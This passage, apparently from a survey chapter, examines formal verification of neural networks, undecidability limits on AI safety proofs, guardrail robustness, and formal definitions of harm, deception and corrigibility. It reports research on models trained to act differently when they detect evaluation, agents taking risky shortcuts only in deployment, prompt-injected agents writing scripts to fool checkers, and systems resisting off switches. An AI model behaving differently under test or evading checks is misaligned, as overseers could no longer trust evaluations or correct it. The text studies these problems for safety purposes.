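The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This overall share depends heavily on the choice of problems, since nearly a third of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers. The results for single groups are more informative:

| Networks | Parameters | Question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
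|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Do variants of a sentence get the same class? | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable in a range of encounters? | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the class survive small pixel changes? | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for one pixel up to all of them | 18 of 18 |

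The largest network was the easiest to verify of the three kinds of image classifier, so difficulty can't depend mainly on the number of parameters. Much depends on how many neurons could be either on or off, since the verifier may have to consider the two cases separately. Changing one pixel leaves most neurons in a large network fixed as either on or off. One group of problems in the competition uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with fewer fixed neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

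VGG-16 was also the largest network in the previous year's competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The permitted changes are small too. In one group of problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Someone who scans an invoice twice will shift the paper by far more, and even a one-pixel shift can turn black pixels white along the edge of every digit.

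Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool has proved the network robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly. The refund company would probably do better with an accurate reader and the check against its own sales records than with a certified reader that makes many more mistakes.

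The verifiers are also part of the trusted base. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Most network verifiers have no small proof-checking kernel like Lean's, so the user has to trust the whole program. Some researchers are working on verifiers that output a proof for a separate program to check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually.

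AI has already made such tools easier to write. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions without an error, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. But it ran out of time on many of the same groups of problems as α,β-CROWN.

### Transformers

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to bound. Neurons in the networks above multiply uncertain values by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each word influences the others, also multiplies uncertain values by one another.

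Suppose q and k both lie in [−1, 1] and we need an upper bound on their product. Two flat bounds are always valid:

qk ≤ q − k + 1
qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The upper formula gives 3, which is far too high, and the lower formula gives exactly −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two results are swapped. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use a ReLU to select whichever formula gives the smaller value, so they can reuse the methods for ordinary networks. They tested this on 1,400 tasks with sentiment classifiers, including a small language model called TinyBERT, and got tighter bounds on most of them, though the verification took somewhat longer. They describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

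The vision transformers in the table had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For changes of at most one brightness level, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 123 of 200 cases, and another tool, ACT, reported success in all 200. However, the test excluded nearly every case with a known counterexample, and no tool found one in the rest, so a program that always answered "robust" would have matched ACT's score.

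Text poses a further problem because it has no obvious measure of distance, which proofs about nearby inputs need. Verifiers for text usually represent words or sentences as lists of numbers and let those numbers vary. For example, some of the sentence classifiers in the table are meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, researchers generated variants with the same meaning, used a separate language model to turn each variant into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then checked every point in the box.

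The proofs succeeded for 418 boxes and failed for 662. A failure may not matter, because the point that caused it may not correspond to any real sentence. Even where a proof succeeded, a user could phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Another approach is to train a whole network so that its output can never change by more than K times the change in its input. But the limits for separate layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that keeping K small also weakens the sharp focus on particular words that gives transformers their power.

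### Randomised smoothing

For networks too large to bound, there are weaker guarantees that come from running the network many times. The best known is randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published its standard version in 2019. It works like this:

1. Make many copies of the image x and add different random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy.
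3. Return the most common answer.

Suppose the network gives the same answer with probability p on noisy copies of x, where p is more than one half. Then no change to x smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The reason is that changing x only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that an answer with 99% of the old cloud must keep more than half of the new one.

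With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore still holds if an attacker changes one value from 0 to 1. But a photograph of the usual size for these tests has 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.003 in each, which is less than one brightness level.

Smoothing works for any network because it uses only the network's outputs. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and certified that 49% of test images would be classified correctly under every change up to R = 0.5. The guarantee is probabilistic because p is estimated from a sample. They used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

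The guarantee also applies only to the majority answer, so the company would have to run the network many times on every invoice. And noise strong enough to give a useful radius might hide the decimal comma.

### Proofs from understanding a network

Another way to reduce the computation a proof needs is to find out how the network works and use this in the proof. Gross and colleagues tried this in 2024 on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Each number has 64 possible values, so one can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This would be impossible with 20 numbers instead of four.

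The researchers found that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output. A proof can follow the same steps. It first checks, for pairs of numbers, that the larger one gets more attention. It then checks that copying gives the right answer whenever the difference in attention is big enough. Checking pairs takes far less computation than checking every list.

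"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of proving guarantees about a network's accuracy, using 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was that real weights deviate slightly from the explanation of how the network works, in ways that have no pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these allowances add up from step to step.

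Later in 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than checking every input, and for 45% of the networks they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. But there are only 14,400 inputs, so checking them all is easy. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the explanations are right than that the method will scale.

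The guarantees are also averages, so a network that is right on 95% of inputs could still be wrong on the ones an attacker chooses. A robustness proof, by contrast, covers every input within its radius.

### Why nobody can prove that a frontier model never deceives

Frontier models, the most capable AI models, are far too large for these methods. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, while the largest models with published weights have more than a trillion. A proof that a model never deceives would also have to cover every conversation, whereas a robustness proof covers only small changes to one image.

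Agarwal and colleagues show that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers must, in the worst case, try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten items long. They propose turning a transformer into a simpler machine with finitely many states, which existing tools can analyse. So far their construction handles only a single-layer transformer, and it requires a table of outputs for all texts up to a chosen length, which grows exponentially with that length.

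Even a verifier that could handle any network would need a specification, and there isn't one for deception in ordinary text. Whether "your refund is on its way" deceives a customer depends on facts outside the sentence, including what the model has inferred and what the customer will conclude. Measuring the distance between texts doesn't help either, because adding "not" changes only a few characters but reverses the meaning. Formal definitions of deception exist for simplified settings, but nobody has turned one into a test that a machine could apply to any conversation.

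Imprecise rules would be a problem even for a tiny language model. The rule about card numbers is precise, but frontier models are too large for anyone to prove that they follow it. Faster computers or better algorithms would therefore solve only the problem of size.

In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) concluded that formal and other quantitative methods could not yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work might change this. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed to the assessment at a conference in April 2025. The paper also says that researchers can define dishonesty as a model stating something it treats as false, if they can find out from the model's internals what it treats as true. Where they can't, Song and colleagues call the concept "operationally undefined".

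The conclusion about frontier models still looks right at the end of 2026. Liu and colleagues got better bounds for small classifiers, and Agarwal and colleagues reached one layer. Researchers are working towards verifying larger language models, with methods such as ZonoGPT, but the competition's transformers are no bigger than they were in 2025.

Much more has changed for the other targets that the *Singapore Consensus* lists for formal verification: AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model. The proofs about Signal and the monitors for agents' tool calls all date from 2026, and none of them required proving anything about a neural network.

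## Do undecidability theorems rule out proofs of safe behaviour?

Faster computers and better algorithms will let engineers verify larger neural networks. But some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every program, however fast the computer. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes from this, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm could certify a truly general AI system as permanently safe. Such arguments rest mainly on a theorem that Rice proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953).

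### Rice's theorem

Let φₓ be the function that program x computes, which is undefined on inputs where x runs forever. Let P be a set that contains some but not all of the functions that programs compute. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine in finite time, for every x, whether φₓ is in P.

Suppose the refund agent writes scripts that read an order number and output a list of payments. Call a script safe if it never outputs a payment above 500 euros. Now suppose someone had a checker that always finishes and is right about every script. Take any program M and any input w, and write this script T:

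1. Run M on w and ignore the result.
2. Output a payment of 501 euros.

T is safe exactly when M runs forever on w, so the checker's answer for T would also settle whether M halts on w. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every M and w. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that reads a program p, uses H to predict whether p halts when given its own code, and then does the opposite. H's prediction would then be wrong when D is given its own code, because D would halt exactly when H predicted that it would not.

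The same construction works for any property P that the theorem covers. If a program that runs forever on every input has the property, step 2 imitates a program that lacks it, and vice versa. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as "contains no loop", and a machine can easily check many of these.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is safe. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The proof that P ⊆ A for the payment software covers infinitely many runs, but only of one small program that its authors kept simple.

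Even some short programs are very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if one isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. A company can decline to run such a program.

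Another reply is that real machines are finite. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes building only machines that always halt. A language model with fixed weights and a limited input length already has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items and a maximum input length of a million items, there are about 10^4,700,000 inputs of full length. The obstacle is then the amount of computation needed, not undecidability, as with the NP-completeness of network verification.

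Engineers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to verify. Scripts in a language without open-ended loops always finish, and the Ethereum blockchain limits the computation each transaction can use and stops any that exceed the limit.

Finally, a checker may reject whatever it can't prove safe. Linux does this with small programs that users want to run inside the kernel. Such a checker is sound, meaning it never accepts an unsafe program, but it also rejects some safe ones. For example, a rule against any script that mentions a payment above 500 euros would reject "if 2 + 2 = 5, pay 501 euros", even though that script never pays anything.

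How many safe programs a checker rejects depends on how sophisticated it is. Pérez-Acle applied a similarly crude rule to every possible machine of a very simple kind. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods settled 98.2% of 483,641 short programs without an error.

### Rulebooks for programs that an agent writes

Pérez-Acle's main theorem, from November 2026, asks for less than a checker that always finishes. A gatekeeper reads a program and searches for evidence that it is safe or unsafe, for as long as it likes. He makes three assumptions. Programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory. The requirement concerns only visible behaviour. And every verdict needs finite evidence that a machine can check. He then proves what such evidence can establish:

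| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Its published output doesn't depend on a secret | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |

If a program takes the forbidden action, a record of its run up to and including that action confirms that it violated the first requirement. For secrecy, two outputs that have matched so far may still differ later, and if one of them stops, an observer can't tell whether the program has finished or is just slow.

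Every sound rulebook also fails to certify a safe program only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checker. This program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to certify it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the rulebook would certify an unsafe program, which a sound rulebook cannot do. The program therefore never finds any evidence and never performs the forbidden action, so it is safe.

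A time limit makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker is wrong about that program if it finishes before the deadline.

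Such programs are rare unless somebody writes them deliberately. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. For programs of 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while a 128-step test missed none, whatever the program's length. But an attacker who controls the refund agent through prompt injection could make it write a script designed to fool a known checker.

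The company should therefore run the agent's scripts in a sandbox with a time limit and send every payment through the monitor. The monitor only has to recognise a forbidden payment when a script requests it, so it doesn't need to predict what the script will do. Pérez-Acle also advises wording requirements as observable actions, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because a finite record can confirm that a program took them.

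### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a machine can check one fixed, finite system, though this may take more resources than is practical. His more ambitious result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be an update rule that turns program x into its successor Φ(x). He assumes that Φ always finishes, that what the successor does depends only on what x does, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He then uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under one further technical condition, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the update preserves x's status as safe or unsafe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that no certifier can judge every proposed self-improvement.

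He infers that even when we know a system is safe today, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after the next update. His own example shows that this doesn't follow from his theorem. In it, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and the update removes the answers for all inputs except 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the updated one isn't. The only undecidable part is whether the current program is safe.

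Some update rules do behave as he claims. An update could take a number that a safe program outputs, run the program indexed by that number, and then pay out 501 euros. Whether the successor is safe then depends on whether an arbitrary program halts.

But engineers can choose the update rule. If the system installs an update only with a machine-checked proof that the new version is safe, no update turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and the theorem no longer applies. The system then has to forgo safe improvements for which nobody finds a proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares this rule with one that relies on a classifier. For a wide range of risk budgets, a classifier can't keep the total risk from harmful updates finite and also go on accepting good ones. With the proof requirement, the benefits grow in proportion to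 the number of updates.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by another AI can't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. His proof assumes that supervisors judge all of a system's behaviour and also rewrite themselves. Lean's kernel, which is small and fixed, does neither, yet it can check proofs from far more capable systems. The refund company's monitor is similar, and the proof about it still holds with a new version of the language model because it never relied on the old one.

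### Models that behave differently under test

If a company can't prove something about its model, it will probably test the model instead. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that such tests can't distinguish between two models that behave identically in the tested conversations but differently elsewhere. The proof assumes that two such models are possible, that evaluators see only a finite set of conversations, and that models can adapt their behaviour to clues that they are being tested.

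This conclusion barely does more than restate the third assumption, so the important question is whether real models can behave this way. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced normal use. After training on about 1,500 examples, it did this on every new request. But the behaviour was fragile, and when he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. The experiment shows that such a model is easy to build on purpose, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

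He also simulated agents that had to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always had guardrails in tests but only half the time in use. One agent took risky shortcuts when guardrails were scarce. It failed 0.008% of 100,000 test runs, about the same as a careful agent's 0.009%. In use, it failed 48.4% of runs, while the careful agent failed 0.024%.

Making tests resemble real work reduces the problem. If I is the amount of information that a model's surroundings give it about whether it is under test, the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most

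√(2I)

assuming that the two situations are equally likely beforehand. I is in nats, a unit in which one fair coin flip carries about 0.69. With I = 0.005, the difference is at most ten percentage points. However, a model that never misled a customer in tests and misled one in a thousand in use would be well within this bound.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem limits what testing can show, but it doesn't rule out proofs. A proof about the model's weights could cover conversations that nobody tested, though no one can yet produce such a proof for a frontier model. Santos-Grueiro suggests examining the model's internal activity, which may differ even where the outputs agree, but doesn't claim that current tools can guarantee anything.

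### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails include filters meant to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

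Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers this claim about a forbidden prompt x and a large number n:

every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits, so the claim "no program of up to n bits outputs x" is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x. Suppose a checker could confirm the claim for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first x for which the checker confirms the claim. That program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n (20 bits for n = 1,000,000), plus a fixed amount for the search. For large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits and outputs x, which contradicts the claim.

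Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But his proof shows only that a checker can't confirm that certain prompts have no short description, and a filter doesn't need to confirm this to block them. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it is finite and lets no attack through. His version of the proof for models with limited input has the same gap.

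Actual attacks are better evidence that guardrails fail. Attackers hide requests in poems, role-play or pictures made of text characters, and Vassilev cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. This evidence alone makes it reasonable for NIST to recommend that organisations keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks take more resources than attackers have. The refund company's verified payment limit is one way to contain the damage.

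### Can people decide what machines cannot?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI, which seems to give people an advantage over AI. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

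In the simplest case, A is an AI system that always finishes, and G is a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G halts, G loops forever. Otherwise G halts. A safe system can't answer that G halts, because the answer would be false, so G halts. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can follow this proof, but A can never give the correct answer.

The human succeeds because G consults A and not the human. A second AI system could also solve the original problem. If G instead consulted a person who never made false claims, an AI system could give the correct answer but that person couldn't. The human's proof also depends on A actually being safe, which trust alone doesn't establish.

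The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that people can outdo machines in general. They reasoned that people can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. Critics reply that people can't be sure their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people can outdo machines in general.

None of the results here shows that people can decide what machines can't. Rice's theorem also applies to a reviewer who follows a method that a computer could carry out. It doesn't apply to a reviewer who uses some other kind of method, but that doesn't show that the reviewer's answers are right. A person at the refund company who had to judge the Goldbach program would face the same difficulty as any checker. They could refuse to run it or give it a time limit, but software can do both too. The company still has to decide how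 many useful scripts to refuse in return for a guarantee.

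## Can harm, honesty and human control be specified well enough to prove?

The refund company can run its agent's scripts in a sandbox and check every payment, but both measures enforce rules that somebody has already written. People most want an AI system to harm nobody, tell the truth and let people stop or correct it, and these requirements are harder to write as rules. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of all three. One of the most successful attempts to make physical safety provable is a rule about how far one car should stay behind another.

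### A provable following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their rule for following another car sets this minimum distance:

d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + ρ·a)²/(2·b) − w²/(2·c)

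or zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration, b is the least braking it can count on, and c is the front car's greatest braking.

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating for ρ seconds before it reacts, then brakes at b. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. If the gap is at least the difference between the two distances, the rear car stops in time.

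Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The distance is about 43 metres with b = 4 m/s² and about 24 metres with b = 6 m/s². The proof holds for both values, and people have to choose between them. A lane of 4.5-metre cars carries about 1,500 an hour at the larger distance and 2,500 at the smaller one. But a manufacturer that chooses 6 m/s² is relying on its cars always being able to brake that hard. If a car manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it will hit the stationary car in front at about 45 km/h.

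The proof is feasible because the rule leaves out almost everything about the car. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition, such as the minimum distance, paired with a response, such as braking. Neither includes the car's internal workings, so a neural network can do the driving. A simple backup controller takes over when the condition fails and hands control back once the condition holds with a margin. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof for cars travelling along a lane, and *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to intersections.

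Even so, the original formula can miss a crash that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the rear car is still accelerating when the front car starts to brake, and the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres before the rear car slows to the front car's speed. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this problem and added a case to the formula.

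They also showed that the value of b depends on the tyres, the road surface, the slope, the curve of the road and how worn or hot the brakes are. A single value that was safe on an icy hill would make the car so cautious on a dry, flat road that few people would want it. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, each with its own values and its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has recognised which category it is in.

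RSS also doesn't guarantee that nobody gets hurt. The proof holds only if every road user follows certain principles of responsible driving, according to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024). A car hit from behind while waiting at a red light has broken no rule. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes the aim as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. This works for braking because the physics is well understood and most people agree that a driver should be able to stop behind the car in front.

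### Harm

A general definition of harm can't rely on equations of motion. The obvious candidate is that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.

This definition has well-known counterexamples. Suppose a thief steals a customer's refund, and a second thief would have stolen it a minute later. The customer would have lost the money anyway, so the first thief did no harm under the definition. The definition also counts too much as harm. If a company considers giving every customer 50 euros and decides against it, it has harmed them all under the definition.

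Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed a definition in 2022 that handles both cases. It uses a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. It also needs a number u(o) for how good each outcome o is for the person, and a default level D. Its two central conditions for an action x to harm someone are:

- The outcome o is worse than the default, so u(o) < D.
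- Doing x rather than some alternative caused o rather than a better outcome.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here: to test whether an action caused a loss, we can hold some facts fixed while we change the action. If we hold fixed the fact that the second thief took nothing and remove the first theft, the customer keeps the money, so the first thief caused the loss. The company that gives no presents does no harm as long as D is set at the level of a customer who gets no present.

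But people have to choose D, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Suppose the refund company's contract allows a return fee of 15 euros, which staff nearly always waive, and the agent charges it to one customer. The agent harmed the customer if normal practice sets the default, but not if the contract does. People also choose which variables go into the causal model, and that choice can change what counts as a cause.

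A specification would also have to cover conflicts between people's interests, because a rule against harming anyone would forbid too much. If the agent freezes a suspicious account, it may protect one customer but delay a legitimate refund to another. Someone has to decide how many such delays are acceptable for each fraud prevented.

### Deception

Ward and colleagues published a definition of deception in 2023 for situations that researchers can model as games between agents. A speaker S deceives a listener T about a statement φ if

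- S intentionally causes T to believe φ,
- φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

To apply this to machines, they define belief and intention in terms of behaviour. Roughly, T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S intends an effect if the effect was a reason for its choice, meaning that a different choice would have served S just as well if the effect had been guaranteed anyway.

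An agent tells a customer "your refund is on its way" while the refund still awaits approval, and the customer believes it and stops calling. The agent deceived the customer if its other actions show that it treats the refund as unapproved and if it chose these words to stop the calls. If it misread the refund's status, it made an honest mistake. The definition separates these cases well, and it also covers a true statement chosen to create a false belief.

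It leaves out other cases the company would care about. An agent that writes vaguely about the right to appeal may leave a customer unsure whether one exists, but this isn't deception, because the customer has no false belief. An agent that picks whatever sounds fluent, without aiming to influence what the customer believes, doesn't deceive either, though it may mislead people every day. Requirement 6 forbids misleading customers, so even a perfect test for deception wouldn't be enough.

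The definition is also hard to apply because it requires knowing what this customer would have done after learning the truth, and what the agent would have written if the customer had already held the belief. In a small game, both answers follow from the model. In customer service, the company can rerun the agent on altered conversations to test what it would have written, but it has no such way to test what the customer would have done.

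### Accepting correction

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people stop or correct it. One early idea was to make the system indifferent to its off button by giving it as much reward for being switched off as it would have expected from carrying on, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But Soares and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that such a system also has no incentive to keep the button working. If it builds a successor, it may leave the button out to save effort.

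Nayebi (2025) proposed a design that addresses this by separating five goals and ranking them:

1. Defer to people when they say stop or wait.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that greatly change what remains possible afterwards.
5. Do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. If disobeying a stop command always loses at least 1,000 points and everything else together can add at most 100, the agent always scores higher by obeying. Nayebi proved that an agent with exactly these goals defers to people in a simple game with an off switch. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, he proved an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The limit depends on how accurately the system has learned the goals and how well it plans.

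The second goal deals with the successor that lacks a button. But obeying a stop command isn't always safe. A self-driving car that stops as soon as its passenger tells it to may stop on a railway crossing. The agent also has to recognise which commands are authorised, or a customer could halt all refunds by writing "this is the supervisor, stop". The third goal needs a definition of truthfulness, which raises many of the same difficulties as deception.

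The limit on violations also depends on the size of the learning error. A company can measure that error in the situations it tests, but an attacker will look for situations it didn't test. Nayebi also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. A fixed time limit makes the question manageable, as it did for the programs in the previous section.

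### Proofs about effects in the world

These definitions concern what happens to people, so a proof that uses them needs a model of the world as well as the software. Some researchers want to build such models and make proof the main way of controlling advanced AI.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that building provably safe systems is the only path to AI that people can be sure of controlling. Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Powerful AI systems would find useful algorithms and write them as ordinary programs with such proofs, and secure hardware would run only these programs. People would need to trust the proof checker, but not the AI that wrote the program.

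Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids having to verify large neural networks, because they expect that the deployed programs generally won't be neural networks. They want people to keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Some of their examples are easy to specify, such as a computer that nobody can get into without valid credentials. But they also want DNA synthesis machines and drones that won't operate without a proof of safety, and they write that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies should run only versions that provably never lie.

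A year later, a larger group including both of them set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Like ordinary formal verification, it uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, but the world model has to cover how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.

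The verifier's guarantee can be a proof that violations never happen, but it can also be a limit on their probability. If the researchers aren't sure which world model is right, they can use a set of models and require, for every model M in the set,

P_M(the AI violates the specification) ≤ ε

Somebody has to choose ε, the acceptable risk, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to do it, ideally through collective deliberation. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

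They cite Beckers and colleagues' work as one way to define harm, and acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. As a partial remedy, they suggest writing definitions for particular settings, or using several specifications at once. RSS, for example, is a definition for one setting, and its requirement that a car keep its distance can be specified without defining harm in general.

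### Can anyone model biology and society?

Critics mostly accept that the verifier could work but doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a system of symbols, so it can guarantee only what happens in a simplified description of the world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified properties of its onboard software but had no proof about the landing itself, which a faulty transistor could still have ruined.

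Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar objection. He would rather researchers spent their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether each danger is real.

Both critics object to the idea of a DNA synthesis machine that proves its products safe. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant a machine proven to make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved, not one that works out from biology which sequences are safe. If P is the set of sequences the machine has made and A is the set the board has approved, the specification is P ⊆ A, which has the same form as the one for large refunds.

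Engineers could plausibly prove this, at least for the machine's software. But the board would still have to decide which sequences are harmless, and the proof would not help it decide. The critics also had good reason to read the proposal as more ambitious than this, because Tegmark and Omohundro had written that AI for biochemical design would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

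Ammann defends a more ambitious use of world models. She agrees that every model is wrong in some details, but argues that it can still support a guarantee if it allows for everything that can really happen. Then, if nothing the model allows is harmful, nothing that can really happen is harmful either. The model doesn't need to predict exactly what will happen or have complete data about the starting point.

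Her example is a check on whether a new virus could infect people. One could examine every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether the virus could use it to enter a cell. If no pair lets it in, the virus can't infect anyone. This avoids having to simulate a human body, which would be necessary to predict the virus's effects. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies because it errs on the side of safety. Ammann says that the wider system of biological defences she envisions is still too hard to build.

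This answers the claim that a guarantee needs a perfect simulation, but no proof inside the model can show that R ⊆ M for a real virus. In the braking example, c = 8 m/s² covers every front car that brakes more gently, but not one with racing tyres that brakes at 11 m/s². Engineers can measure tyres, but for proteins they would need to know that they had listed every way into a cell and hadn't underestimated any of them.

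The specification is also narrower than "harmless". A virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass the check because it never enters a human cell, but it could cause a famine.

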